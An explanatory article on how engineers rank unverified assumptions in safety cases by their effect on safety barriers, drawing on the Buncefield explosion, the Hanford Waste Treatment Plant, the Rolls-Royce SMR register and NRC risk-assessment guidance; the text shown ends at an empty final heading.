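# Ranking unverified assumptions in safety cases by their effect on safety barriers

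## Safety cases, barriers and unverified assumptions

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants, fuel depots and railways write safety cases, often because regulators require them, and developers of advanced AI have begun to do the same. Every safety case relies on assumptions, which it takes as true without proving them. An assumption is unverified if nobody has yet confirmed it by test, analysis, inspection or operating experience. A large project usually has more unverified assumptions than its engineers can check at once, so they have to decide which to check first. One way is to rank the assumptions by how each would affect the system's barriers if it proved false. Barriers are the measures meant to keep a hazard from causing harm.

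### Claims, arguments and evidence

A UK nuclear site licence requires its holder to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), the Office for Nuclear Regulation's (ONR) guide for its inspectors, divides the reasoning in a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that can be shown to be true or false. Evidence is the facts that support the claim, such as test results, calculations and operating records. The argument explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim. Broad claims are broken down into narrower ones until a particular document supports each of the narrowest.

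Tank 912, at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England, is a small enough system to show how the parts fit together. It could hold 6 million litres. A gauge displayed the fuel level on a control-room screen and triggered alarms at three heights. An independent switch above the highest alarm level was designed to close the valves on the incoming pipelines automatically. A concrete retaining wall, or bund, surrounded the tank to hold any spill, with drains and catchment areas beyond it.

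A safety case for filling this tank might start from the claim that operators can fill it without an overflow that injures people or pollutes the ground. The argument could be that petrol overflows only if the gauge and the switch both fail during one delivery, and that the bund would then hold whatever escaped. This argument depends on three narrower claims, about the gauge, the switch and the bund. The evidence for the switch would be its periodic test records, and the evidence for the bund would be a comparison of its drawings with the design code.

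All three claims proved false on the night of 10 December 2005. The gauge stuck, the switch did not operate, and more than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped before the vapour exploded shortly after six in the morning. The explosion injured over 40 people, the fire lasted five days, and fuel and firefighting chemicals leaked through the bunds into the groundwater. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, written by the two British regulators that investigated the accident, traces the switch's failure to a missing padlock. The padlock was meant to hold the switch's test lever in its working position after a test, but the installers seem to have taken it for an anti-tamper device and left it off. Staff tested the switch periodically, so there was real evidence that it worked. But inferring that it would work that night meant assuming that it stayed operable after each test, and nobody had checked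 that assumption.

### What counts as an unverified assumption

The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (SCSC, 2021), the Safety-Critical Systems Club's manual for drawing safety arguments as diagrams, defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". One of its examples is the statement that the engineers have identified all credible hazards. But people also make assumptions unintentionally, and engineers can rank only those that somebody has noticed and written down. At Buncefield, the people involved did not realise they were assuming that the switch would work without its padlock. People can also lose track of an assumption that was stated openly. ONR lists among the common faults of safety cases an early, unsupported judgement that two safety systems are far enough apart for fire safety, which later chapters treat as fact.

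Assumptions also differ in the direction in which they err. Bani-Mustafa, Flage and colleagues distinguish three types in *An extended method for evaluating assumptions deviations in quantitative risk assessment*. An optimistic assumption makes the risk look smaller than it is, a conservative one makes it look larger, and a best-judgement assumption is meant to be realistic. For example, the flow in the pipeline filling Tank 912 with petrol rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion, without the supervisors' knowledge. If 1,000 cubic metres of space remain when an alarm sounds, the staff have about 109 minutes to act at the lower rate and about 67 at the higher rate. An analyst who assumed 550 as a best judgement would have overestimated the time available at the higher rate by some 40 minutes. An analyst who assumed 900 as a conservative figure would have underestimated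 the time available for most of the evening, but that error would have been harmless.

A wrong conservative assumption therefore tends to cost money through overdesign, while a wrong optimistic or best-judgement one can take the system past its safety limit. But when the choice is between two designs, uneven conservatism can make the riskier one look safer, as Bani-Mustafa and colleagues point out. Assumptions labelled conservative also deserve some suspicion in practice, because ONR's inspectors have seen safety cases in which a margin added to cover one uncertainty was then used up to excuse another.

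Three other things often sit in the same project registers as unverified assumptions, and they call for different work.

A known defect needs repair. The gauge on Tank 912 was already known to be unreliable. It had stuck 14 times in little more than three months, and staff had repeatedly freed it or called in the maintenance contractor.

A requirement states what has to be true. Industry codes required the joints in the bunds to be impermeable and fire resistant. The unverified assumption was the claim in the site operator's safety report that the site complied with those codes. According to the Competent Authority, a review of the detailed design would have shown that this claim was false, because the joints in three of the bunds lacked waterstops, the strips that seal a joint between concrete slabs.

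An accepted residual risk is a risk that remains after the barriers are in place and that a responsible body has assessed and approved. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, give the example of an aircraft that steers itself along a wet runway at dusk. They rate the risk of its running off the side as medium before they count any barriers and as low after they count five. The severity rating stays the same, but the probability falls. Everyone concerned knows that some risk remains, so its existence doesn't need to be verified. Its rating, however, depends on assumptions about how well the five barriers work, and if one of those assumptions is wrong, the approval loses its basis.

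A statement can move from one category to another. OMG, a software standards consortium, publishes a data model for safety cases in which a claim can be labelled "assumed", "needsSupport" or, if counter-evidence has overturned it, "defeated". "Assumed" might have been the right label for a claim that the gauge was reliable when the tank came back from maintenance in August 2005, but by December the right label was "defeated".

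### Barriers, and how a false assumption reaches them

A barrier is a physical, technical or human measure that stops a hazard from causing harm or limits the harm. It can consist of equipment, people with a defined role, the actions they must take, or a mixture of these. Norway's offshore safety regulator, the PSA, defines barriers fairly narrowly in *Principles for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (2017). A written procedure may describe what a barrier needs, but the regulator does not count it as part of the barrier, because almost anything helpful would then qualify and nobody could set a performance requirement that an inspector can verify.

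Preventive barriers act before the hazardous event and mitigative barriers act after it. If the event is petrol leaving the tank, the gauge with its alarms and the high-level switch are preventive, and the bund and drains are mitigative. The division depends on which event is chosen. For example, the Norwegian regulator, now called Havtil, lists preventing ignition as a barrier function, and this mitigates a leak but prevents a fire. A mitigative measure can also add to the danger. At Buncefield, someone pressed the fire alarm, which started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the vapour.

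Defence in depth uses several barriers so that one failure alone does not lead to harm. ONR describes five levels for nuclear facilities. The first prevents abnormal operation through design, and the second detects and controls it if it occurs. The third controls the faults that the designers planned for, the fourth deals with severe conditions beyond those, and the fifth limits the radiological consequences of a large release. The levels should be independent of one another as far as practicable, and much of the difficulty with assumptions concerns this independence.

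The mildest effect of a false assumption is to weaken one barrier. With the misjudged flow rate, the alarm still sounds and the supervisor can still respond, but has less time to do so. Engineers call this barrier degradation, a term that also covers the complete loss of a barrier. The padlock caused a complete loss, since the switch could not act at all. In both cases the remaining barriers are unaffected, and whether harm follows depends on them.

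An unverified assumption is worse when two or more barriers depend on it. One company, Motherwell Control Systems, had installed the high-level switch on Tank 912 and also maintained the gauge. The site operator had assessed how the contractor's staff protected themselves on site, but not their technical ability. Both of the tank's level controls therefore depended on the assumption that these staff were competent. The staff did not understand the switch, and they never investigated why the gauge kept sticking. Supervisors relied more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, but the switch was often inoperable, which left them more dependent on the gauge. The Competent Authority found that management had not examined the two weaknesses together.

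Invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose the gauge fails in one filling out of 100, and so does the switch. If the failures are independent, both fail together in one filling out of 10,000. Now suppose that a false shared assumption also disables both at once in one filling out of 1,000. Both then fail together in about one filling out of 900, eleven times as often as before, although each control on its own is almost as reliable as it was. Testing the gauge and the switch separately would be unlikely to reveal the difference.

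Finally, a false assumption can open a consequence pathway (a sequence of events from failure to harm) that no barrier blocks. One such assumption is that the engineers have identified all credible hazards, since nobody designs a barrier for a hazard missing from the list. Harm can then occur even if every existing barrier works. For example, a bund is designed to hold liquid, but the vapour from Tank 912 spread well beyond the bund and formed a cloud about 360 metres across.

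A barrier can also be in the right place but too small. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, describes the September 2008 accident at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator near Geneva. An electrical fault released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel, and the flow was well above that of the maximum credible incident in an earlier risk analysis. CERN then revised the scenario and changed its protection measures. To address this kind of error, the Norwegian regulator asks for robust barriers, meaning barriers with some margin in case assumptions change or turn out wrong. This margin helps if the size of an accident was underestimated, but does little if nobody thought of the pathway that led to it.

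### Why engineers rank assumptions

A project cannot verify everything before building begins because much of the evidence does not exist yet. In ONR's description of a nuclear project, the safety case at the concept stage is mainly a statement of intent, with claims and principles that later work has to substantiate. Detailed analysis comes before construction, when the project normally freezes the design and puts further changes under formal control. Some claims about equipment have to wait until commissioning, when there is equipment to test. A project may carry an unresolved issue from one stage to the next, at increasing regulatory risk, as long as it resolves the issue before operation.

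The engineering cost of correcting an assumption also rises the later the error is found. The bund around Tank 12, on the site next to Tank 912, dated from 2002. Its specification required it to retain liquid, but the company did not properly assess changes during design and construction, and the joints were built without waterstops. This omission is easy to correct on a drawing, but correcting it in finished concrete means breaking open the joints or covering them. If a more central assumption, such as the distance between two safety systems, is found to be wrong at a late stage, the designers may have to rearrange the building and redo every analysis that used the old layout.

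Checking an assumption takes money and specialists' time, which leaves less of both for checking others. Treating all assumptions alike is also a problem. Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the 2006 loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, which killed 14 servicemen, criticised safety cases for giving minor hazards the same attention as catastrophic ones. ONR reprints this criticism for its inspectors.

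A ranking sets the order for checking assumptions, but even the lowest-ranked ones still need to be checked. Otherwise, people may gradually come to treat a low-ranked assumption as accepted, though nobody decided to accept it. ONR's inspectors have seen something similar in safety cases that defer problems to a forward action plan with uncertain dates. The guide instead asks for each unresolved issue to appear in the safety case with a timescale for resolving it.

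Methods of ranking differ a good deal, but all of them answer some mixture of three questions.

- **How bad would it be if the assumption were false?** This depends on which barriers it touches and on what is left when they fail. Reactor analysts can put numbers on part of the answer with importance measures, which express how much the calculated risk changes when one element of a risk model fails or works perfectly. Later checks matter as well. In an example from SCSC, an error in the design documents of an insulin pump counts for little, because tests on the finished pump should reveal it.
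- **How likely is it to be false?** The same example relies partly on the absence of reported faults in the word-processing software behind the documents. That is weak support unless people report faults consistently. At Buncefield the electronic defect log did not record the gauge's 14 failures, and the operations manager did not know how frequent they were.
- **How costly is it to check?** The cost includes delay and scarce expertise as well as money.

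The three answers can lead to different rankings. Anyone could have learned what the padlock was for by asking the switch's manufacturer. Checking the state of the bund joints would have taken a review of drawings. Finding out how violent an explosion a petrol overflow could cause would have been far harder, and the Competent Authority judged that nobody could reasonably have anticipated the actual severity from what people knew at the time. An engineer who started with the easiest check would have begun with the padlock. Starting with the worst outcome might have meant spending years on explosion research while the switch remained inoperable. Anyone who produces a single ordered list has decided how much each of the three answers should count, even if the list does not show it.

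## Two nuclear projects and their lists of assumptions: Hanford and the Rolls-Royce SMR

The Hanford site in Washington State made plutonium for US nuclear weapons. The work left 56 million gallons of highly contaminated waste in 177 underground tanks, about a third of which leak, according to Spokane Public Radio's *Hanford nuclear cleanup gets federal budget bump* (2026). Bechtel National is building the Waste Treatment Plant there for the US Department of Energy, to turn the waste into glass. Construction began in 2002, before the design was finished, and the engineers had to size pipes, vessels and ventilation using unconfirmed figures.

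### The Board's findings and the Department's reply

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2002), an independent federal body that oversees safety at the Department's weapons sites, sent staff to review the plant's safety analysis twice in 2002. In November, the Board reported that the design calculations contained "numerous unverified assumptions" and incomplete inputs that "were not being properly tracked".

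At the first visit, in spring, Bechtel was not tracking the assumptions behind its safety analyses. By the second, in summer, it had put a good deal of work into a database but had not yet started using it. The staff also found that Bechtel's safety group was waiting for data on how nitric acid reacts with aged resin, while its research group believed the experiments were complete and planned no more. A list of assumptions alone would not have settled this disagreement. The resin removes radioactive caesium from the waste, and it can overheat and explode if the power fails. One possible safeguard was to wash the caesium off in an emergency. The design team had preferred emergency cooling water, partly because it was unsure how acid and resin would react, so an unverified assumption had already influenced the choice of barrier.

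The Board's staff asked Bechtel to record how significant each assumption was to the design and what research it needed, and to prioritize the verification work.

Replying in January, the Department of Energy (2003) agreed. The database had existed since October 2001, but Bechtel had issued no instructions for it until July 2002, and the early entries were inconsistent. The new instructions required five items for each unverified assumption:

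- the system it concerned
- the assumption itself
- the reason for thinking it valid
- how sensitive the analysis was to it
- how the project would close it.

The Department promised to add a system that prioritized assumptions by how much each affected a calculation's result and therefore, potentially, the design. Analysts were to start using it in the calculations for the June 2003 update of the safety reports.

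To close an assumption, analysts first checked whether a research report had settled the matter. If it had not, designers and safety analysts met to look for a design feature that would make the assumption unnecessary. They requested more research only if they found none. By January 2003 they had made about 20 requests, of which 12 had been approved and three withdrawn or rejected. The project also tied the database to construction. Before engineers could get certain drawings approved, they had to close any open assumptions behind them or get the safety analysis manager's agreement to leave them open.

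None of this helps if people fail to enter an assumption properly. Bechtel had concluded that the resin could never touch sodium permanganate, a strong oxidiser. Part of the protection was the liquid that would always remain in the bottom of a vessel and dilute any permanganate added by mistake. An operator who later emptied the vessel would unknowingly remove that protection. Bechtel's procedures allowed analysts to record such assumptions as free-text notes, which nobody could search, and this one had not been properly entered in the database. The Department committed to removing the option of using notes.

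Bechtel then checked its records for one system in each of three buildings. It found no important assumption missing, though three systems are a small sample. It also found that closing the assumptions still required much work, but that staff could close many of them straight away.

### Hydrogen, cooling and mixing

Radioactive waste gives off hydrogen, which becomes flammable at about 4% in air. The plant's barrier against an explosion is the purge, a flow of air through the space above the waste in each vessel. It is meant to keep hydrogen below a quarter of the flammable concentration, or about 1%. The airflow needed depends on how much hydrogen the waste produces. In 2002 Bechtel was estimating this with a model developed in the early 1990s for one of Hanford's tanks. The model used thermodynamic data from a single sample of another tank's waste.

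The Board's staff found that the model underestimated hydrogen in a third tank, AW-101, by about 25%. Waste from that tank was due to be among the first the plant treated. Bechtel had also sized the purge for normal operating temperatures, although hydrogen production can rise exponentially with temperature. In its reply, the Department added that the model ignored alpha radiation, because the solids that emit most of it settle to the bottom of the storage tanks. But the new plant would stir those solids into the liquid.

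Bechtel tested the model, concluded that it was not conservative and adopted a newer one. The Department also pointed to a safety factor already in the design, which required the purge to supply at least 100 times as much air as the waste produced hydrogen. The Department had thought this factor large enough to cover errors in the model.

The following estimates assume that hydrogen leaves the waste as fast as it forms and mixes evenly with the air. One part of hydrogen to 100 parts of air gives a concentration of about 1%, so the factor of 100 only just meets the plant's own limit. If the model's prediction is 25% too low, the true rate is a third higher than predicted and the concentration rises to 1.3%, which is over the limit but still far from flammable. Near boiling point, however, the newer model predicts roughly ten times as much hydrogen as the old one, so a purge sized with the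 old model would leave about 9% hydrogen, more than twice the flammable concentration. The same assumption could therefore rank low for normal operation and near the top for an accident in which the waste overheats.

Such an accident was possible because the cooling of the pretreatment vessels had no safety classification and so no backup power. It would also have affected a second barrier, the filters that keep radioactive particles out of the outside air, because hot waste gives off more vapour and droplets, which load the filters. A preliminary calculation that Bechtel made after the staff asked indicated that one tank boiling for eight hours could challenge the filters. Both the purge and the filters therefore depended on the assumption that the vessels would stay cool.

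The Department disputed how serious this was. It estimated that most vessels would take at least 270 hours, or about 11 days, to boil, which would give staff time to restore cooling. It also thought the filters could reasonably be expected to cope, because the calculation left out this delay and several processes that remove droplets from the air. The Department may well be right, but its argument replaces one assumption with another, about what staff could do in the 11 days after an accident. The project eventually chose a more robust approach, in which designers would work out the purge for vessels that had gone a whole year without cooling, making the exact time available to staff much less important.

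Mixing also affects the purge because thick waste traps hydrogen. If a lot of hydrogen escapes at once, the gas above the waste can become flammable even though the purge is large enough on average. To release the hydrogen gradually, the plant relies on pulse jet mixers, which use compressed air to draw waste in and push it out. In 2003 the Department was treating the mixers' ability to do this as a design assumption. If normal ventilation or mixing were lost, the purge and the mixers would both depend on the same safety-classified air supply.

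It took many years to settle whether the mixers would work. The Department of Energy's *Plan and Schedule to Systematically Evaluate the Hazards of Known Technical Issues* was Bechtel's response to a formal recommendation the Board made in 2010. The Department's web page *Hanford*, which lists its correspondence with the Board, shows a May 2019 letter from the Department on resolving concerns about control of the mixers. In the building for high-level waste, the most radioactive part of the waste, the question concerned only four vessels. Bechtel studied them and decided that they would mix adequately, according to Exchange Monitor's *Design Review Finds Vulnerabilities At a Number of Facility Systems*.

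### Margins for earthquakes and erosion

Engineers can also cover an unverified assumption with a margin, as long as they keep the margin until they have checked the assumption. In July 2002 the Board accepted the uncertainty about how strongly an earthquake would shake the plant because the structural design included such a margin. The calculated load on any part of the structure could be no more than 85% of that part's capacity, so the actual load could be about 18% higher than calculated before it reached capacity.

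By December the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2002) had learned that the project would keep this limit only for the foundation slab and the walls up to ground level of the high-level waste building. The design of the upper parts was still largely incomplete, and nobody had learned anything new about the earthquake hazard. The Board objected that a project should reduce margins only after it has a more detailed design or understands the hazard better. It also worried that the floors might shake hard enough to damage safety equipment. Both the building and the equipment inside it therefore depended on the earthquake assumption, and the project might have had to buy stronger equipment and supports. The Energy Secretary answered in March 2003 with a report on what the Department of Energy (2003) had done about margins and federal oversight.

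A database entry for the earthquake load would have had limited use unless it also recorded the margin that made the uncertainty acceptable. Otherwise a structural engineer could remove the margin without knowing that the Board's acceptance depended on it.

Bechtel had also added a margin of an eighth of an inch, about 3 mm, to the walls of pipes carrying gritty waste. The Board's staff objected that the figure came from straight pipes in the chemical industry, whereas solids wear away bends faster. The Department replied that its allowances did cover bends and that Bechtel had explained them badly. It expected to finish confirming them by the end of February 2003. According to its list of correspondence, the Board noted the resolution of erosion and corrosion issues in October 2020, more than 17 years later, though those issues also covered vessels and mixers.

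The pipe wall is a barrier that contains the waste, and some of the pipes run through "black cells", rooms that staff cannot enter for repairs once the plant operates. The Exchange Monitor reported that Bechtel assessed all the piping and vessels in these cells in the high-level waste building and found fewer than a dozen that posed potential risks. Bechtel then identified changes to their design or operation. This comes close to the prioritised verification that the Board's staff had asked for in 2002, because it focused on places where nobody could repair damage from erosion.

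### Hanford in 2025 and 2026

The original legal deadline for turning all the tank waste into glass was 2019. The plant made its first glass in October 2025, from the less radioactive waste, and Spokane Public Radio reports that high-level waste treatment could start in the 2030s. Unverified assumptions explain only part of the delay. A shortage of money is another cause. Congress approved $3.2 billion for the Hanford cleanup in fiscal 2026, while Washington State calculates that meeting all the legal obligations would take $6.15 billion.

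*Safety Design Strategy for the Waste Treatment Project* (Oldenburg, 2025) sets out Bechtel's current plan for the high-level waste building. The Department authorised full construction in April 2003, but 22 years later the building was still in final design, and the project treats it as a new facility for safety approval. The building will start up without the Pretreatment Facility, whose vessel cooling had worried the Board's staff, and will take its waste feed directly. Oldenburg identifies the key inputs and assumptions for this arrangement, which roughly ranks the assumptions as key or not key. The risks to the project's safety decisions are covered separately.

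By June 2026, workers had not managed to run both melters in the low-activity building at once, partly because more oxygen was leaking in than expected, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Feds say they have way to clean up nuclear waste site faster*. The melters heat the waste and the glass-forming materials together, so the leak slows the whole plant.

### The Rolls-Royce register

Rolls-Royce SMR, a British company, is designing a 470-megawatt pressurised water reactor with many factory-built components. Another organisation will operate the reactor, so some assumptions in the company's safety case will depend on that operator. Hanford did not have this problem in the same form.

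Rolls-Royce SMR's *Quality Assurance Topic Report* (2025) describes a process for "Identifying, Recording, and Tracking" such assumptions and commitments. As the safety case develops, staff enter each one in a register for future duty holders, the organisations that will be legally responsible for the plant. Each entry includes how staff identified the assumption or commitment and how they will track it. The register links to the safety case, and the process also covers sharing the entries with future licensees.

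Entry C17.1 in Rolls-Royce SMR's *E3S Case Chapter 17* (2023) commits the future operator to developing its own arrangements for managing safety and quality after the design and build phase. No test at the design stage could verify this, because the operator has not yet set up those arrangements. The register's main purpose for entries like this one is to make sure the right people receive them.

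The company's published account of the register does not describe any ranking. Without one, an operator that received hundreds of entries would have to work out which ones the reactor's main barriers depended on. Ranking matters more for a design intended for several sites, because a false assumption would be repeated at each of them.

In April 2026 the publicly owned company Great British Energy – Nuclear signed a contract for the first of these reactors, which it will build at Wylfa in Wales, according to Business News Wales' *Landmark Agreement Secures Next Step for Small Modular Reactors at Wylfa*. The company may soon become the first recipient of the register. Site-specific design can now begin, along with the checking of assumptions about the site.

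British regulators are examining the Rolls-Royce SMR design in a generic design assessment, a three-step review that does not depend on a particular site. The third step began in July 2024, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Active assessments*, and the regulator expected to finish the whole assessment in December 2026. If satisfied, it will issue a Design Acceptance Confirmation, as it did for an earlier reactor, the UK HPR1000. In 2026, while still in the final step, the design passed a separate legal test that weighs a new nuclear technology's benefits against its drawbacks, as described in Rolls-Royce SMR's *Rolls‑Royce SMR Achieves Major Milestone with Regulatory Justification Decision*.

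ONR and the Environment Agency also want to speed up licensing. They told ministers in September 2026 what they had changed or intended to change, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). If reviews become shorter, knowing which entries in a register deserve attention first will be more useful.

Even an unranked register is useful. It preserves assumptions when staff leave or a design changes hands, and a project team can use it to hold a drawing until someone has dealt with the assumptions behind it. At Buncefield, an entry stating that the high-level switch worked only with its padlock in place might have led someone to look for the padlock.

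But a register can obscure assumptions that several barriers share if staff file each entry under one system, as Hanford's five items suggest. The assumption that the vessels would stay cool could have appeared under cooling, with nothing to show that the purge and the filters also relied on it. An extra field listing every barrier that depends on the assumption would address this and supply the information needed for a ranking. Reactor analysts can also quantify the effect of losing each barrier.

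### Safety classes as an indirect ranking

Most nuclear projects already rank their equipment by its importance to safety, and an assumption can take the rank of the equipment it supports. Hanford assigns each accident one of four severity levels based on its unmitigated consequences, meaning the harm it would do if no safety controls worked. The level determines how many barriers the design needs. The table gives the rules from the Department of Energy's 2003 reply. The single-failure criterion requires a safety system to keep working when any one of its components fails.

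| Severity level | Barriers required | Single-failure criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most severe) | Two or more independent physical barriers | Apply as appropriate |
| 2 | Two or more independent physical barriers | Consider |
| 3 | At least one physical barrier; consider two or more | Not specified |
| 4 | Physical design features, administrative controls or both | Not specified |

An engineer with a long list could begin with the assumptions behind the barriers for level 1 accidents. This needs little new analysis, and the equipment concerned already has to meet stricter requirements.

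This approach works only if the severity level is based on the unmitigated consequences. For one liquid spill in the high-level waste building, the Department calculated that a worker elsewhere on the site would receive a dose of 700 rem if no controls worked. With the air filters intact, the dose fell to 0.0007 rem, a million times less. The project's dose standard for extremely unlikely accidents was 25 rem. An engineer who looked only at the second calculation might conclude that assumptions about this accident hardly mattered, even though the low dose depends on the assumption that the filters work. The Board's staff had found that the project was comparing doses calculated with working filters against its safety standards, and warned that this could hide the filters' importance. The Department replied that its analysts had understood the filters' importance and classified them correctly,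 but it agreed to make the method explicit.

This indirect ranking can place important assumptions too low. The vessel cooling had no safety classification, so any assumption about it would have ranked low, even though losing the cooling could weaken two barriers that ranked high. Safety classes are only as reliable as the hazard analysis behind them. They are also coarse and don't indicate how likely an assumption is to be false.

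### Where the risk is poorly known

Estimates of likelihood can also mislead. Hanford's rules originally set a target frequency of less than once in a million years for the most severe accidents, taking safety controls into account. Bechtel calculated a frequency of 0.65 in a million years for one such accident and did not consider it further. A true frequency just over one and a half times this estimate would have missed the target. The Board's staff found that some of the estimates behind such figures were best guesses rather than conservative ones, and that others were based on similar equipment without a sound technical justification. The Department then dropped the frequency targets from these rules. After that, the choice of barriers depended on how bad an accident could be, and errors in the frequency estimates no longer affected it.

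ONR gives British inspectors similar advice in its Safety Assessment Principles, against which it judges safety cases. Under principle SC.5 of the 2014 edition, a safety case should identify its areas of optimism and uncertainty and their significance, as well as its strengths and any claimed conservatism. Under SC.7, the operator should actively maintain the case and review it regularly throughout the facility's life. Together, the two principles come close to requiring a register that records significance and is kept up to date, but neither prescribes a method for ranking the entries. In its 2026 draft of the principles, ONR also advises inspectors that they may concentrate on the hazard where the risk is poorly known.

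Someone ranking assumptions this way first asks how much harm could follow if the barriers failed, and gives less weight to a probability that nobody can estimate well. This helps avoid dismissing a severe accident because of a doubtful number. But the method cannot distinguish between assumptions about the same hazard. If one hydrogen estimate comes from years of measurements and another from a single sample of a different tank's waste, both receive the same rank, although the second is much more likely to be wrong.

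## Reactor risk assessment: ranking assumptions by the barriers they support

Hanford's severity levels indicate how bad an accident could be, but not how much each barrier reduces the chance of it. For power reactors, analysts can estimate this with a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). They start from initiating events, such as a loss of power from the grid, and follow each one through an event tree, whose branches show safety systems and operator actions succeeding or failing. Fault trees break each system failure into basic events, the smallest failures for which analysts have data, such as a pump failing to start. Some sequences in the event trees end in damage to the reactor core, and the sum of their frequencies is the core damage frequency, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains.

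A diagram in the NRC's glossary of risk terms applies the method to a parachute jump. The jump is the initiating event, and the main and reserve parachutes are the barriers. Of the three possible sequences, only the one in which both parachutes fail harms the jumper.

### How the NRC separates key assumptions from the rest

*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) explains how a plant operator should handle assumptions when it uses a PRA to ask the NRC for a decision. The 2017 edition was still current in August 2026, when the NRC last reviewed its web page *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs*.

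Most of the assumptions concern matters that experts model in different ways. For example, they may disagree about how a coolant pump's seals behave without cooling. An assumption is key if it could change the results enough to influence the decision, so it can be key for one decision and not another.

Suppose an operator wants permission to keep a backup diesel generator out of service for longer during maintenance. The analysis has six steps.

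1. The analysts go through the industry standard for PRAs, requirement by requirement, and write down every assumption they made in meeting it.
2. They set aside assumptions in parts of the model that the decision does not use. The diesels matter when grid power fails, so assumptions about pipe breaks can usually go. They have to stay if the decision also depends on the plant's total core damage frequency.
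3. For each remaining assumption, they record which part of the model it affects, what they assumed, how an alternative would change the model and whether the assumption is conservative. For example, analysts may allow the plant's batteries only two to four hours, although the batteries should last several hours longer if operators switch off equipment they do not need.
4. They drop assumptions that come from a consensus model. This is a published, peer-reviewed and widely adopted model that the NRC has used or accepted for the kind of decision in question.
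5. They repeat these steps for any new assumptions that the proposed change introduces.
6. They calculate whether each remaining assumption could bring the plant's risk up to or past the NRC's guideline for the decision. If it could, it is key.

Analysts should be somewhat cautious about dropping consensus models, because experts can agree on a model without verifying it. Drouin and colleagues acknowledge that such a model still has uncertainty, which analysts should express in its inputs. They also note that there is no agreed list of consensus models. To track what remains unchecked, a project should keep these assumptions in its register, even if a licensing decision doesn't need them.

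The sorting also affects how NRC reviewers spend their time. For light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant, NRC guidance allows reviewers to concentrate on key assumptions and concerns raised by peer reviewers, provided the PRA is acceptable. NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light-Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2022) extends a similar approach to other designs on a trial basis.

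### Risk achievement worth

The last of the six steps usually begins with a deliberately pessimistic test. Analysts take the basic event that depends on the assumption, such as a valve failing to open, and set its probability to 1. They then recalculate the risk and compare it with the baseline. The result is the event's risk achievement worth:

risk achievement worth = risk with the element failed ÷ baseline risk

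A worth of 1 means that losing the element does not change the risk, and a worth of 10 means that losing it makes the risk ten times as high. Some analysts use the difference between the two risks instead of the ratio, according to the NRC's glossary.

Drouin and colleagues give the example of a plant with a baseline core damage frequency of 3 in 100,000 a year and a limit of 5 in 100,000 a year. Dividing the limit by the baseline gives a maximum acceptable worth of about 1.7. If an event's worth is below this, an assumption that affects only that event cannot take the plant over the limit by itself, however wrong it is. If the worth is higher, the assumption is potentially key and needs a more realistic test.

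For that test, analysts calculate how probable the event would have to be for the risk to reach the limit. Suppose, for illustration, that an event in this plant has a probability of 0.01 and a worth of 5. The calculated risk rises linearly with the event's probability and reaches the limit at a probability of about 0.175. The assumption is key if a credible alternative (one with a sound technical basis) gives a probability at least that high. It is not key if the worst credible alternative gives 0.05.

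Sometimes nobody has done the calculation that would supply an alternative. A typical case is whether equipment keeps running after its room loses cooling. An analyst who has assumed that it always fails can instead assume that it never does, to see whether room cooling matters to the decision.

The method therefore considers consequence alone at first. Likelihood comes in later, and only as a yes-or-no judgement about which alternatives are credible.

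Some decisions have guidelines for two quantities, the total core damage frequency and the increase that a proposed change would cause. For these decisions, analysts must recalculate both with the event set to failed. Drouin and colleagues warn that each figure can look acceptable on its own even when the combination is not.

### Assumptions that several barriers share

An assumption about why relief valves stick open may affect every relief valve in the plant. To find the effect of a shared assumption like this, analysts have to set the probabilities of all the events that depend on it to 1 at the same time and recalculate the whole model. They cannot find it by adding up the worths of the individual events.

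Separate assumptions can also interact. When grid power fails, a plant relies on its diesel generators, its batteries and the staff who repair a diesel that does not start. Many diesels need battery power to start, so a repair helps only if it is finished before the batteries run out. A slightly optimistic estimate of either repair time or battery life might do little harm on its own, but if both are optimistic, the plant could be left without power. Drouin and colleagues advise analysts to group such assumptions and test them together.

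Barriers can even share an assumption through their data. Drouin and colleagues describe two valves in parallel, where the system fails only if neither valve opens. Analysts estimate both valves' failure probability from the same records, and the average estimate is 0.0015. Multiplying 0.0015 by itself gives about 2.3 system failures per million demands. But if the estimate is too low for one valve, it is too low for the other too. Allowing for this raises the average system failure rate to 6.0 per million demands, about 2.7 times as high.

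The model needs this correction even if the valves have no physical connection, because the analysts' knowledge of both comes from one source. In a common-cause failure, which is a separate effect, a single cause disables both valves. A PRA should account for both effects.

### What operators do about key assumptions

Instead of verifying a key assumption before the NRC decides, an operator can narrow its request so that the assumption no longer matters, improve the model, or add a compensating measure, such as posting staff to watch for fires where a fire barrier is faulty. Compensating measures depend on their own assumptions. A fire watch helps if fires in that area grow slowly, but it does not protect against a sudden, high-energy electrical fault.

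Another option is to check the assumption after the decision. Suppose an operator wants to relax the special requirements on some equipment, and there is no accepted model of how this affects reliability. The operator can assume that failures become more frequent by a certain factor, show that the effect on risk would be small, and then monitor the equipment to confirm that the increase stays within that factor. This only works if the equipment produces enough data to show a change.

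Assessing a reactor that has not been built is closer to the situation at Hanford. Analysts cannot walk through the building, interview its operators or collect its failure records. They therefore assume that the builders will follow the drawings, that staff will run the plant as the designers intended, that the eventual site will fall within certain limits and that data from other plants apply.

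Drouin and colleagues advise applicants to document these assumptions and the reasons for them, and to validate the assumptions when the information becomes available. Applicants should also expect the regulator to hold them to what they assumed. Recalculating the risk with each assumption changed would rank the entries in a register like Rolls-Royce SMR's by priority, at least those that affect something in the model.

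### Counting lost barriers

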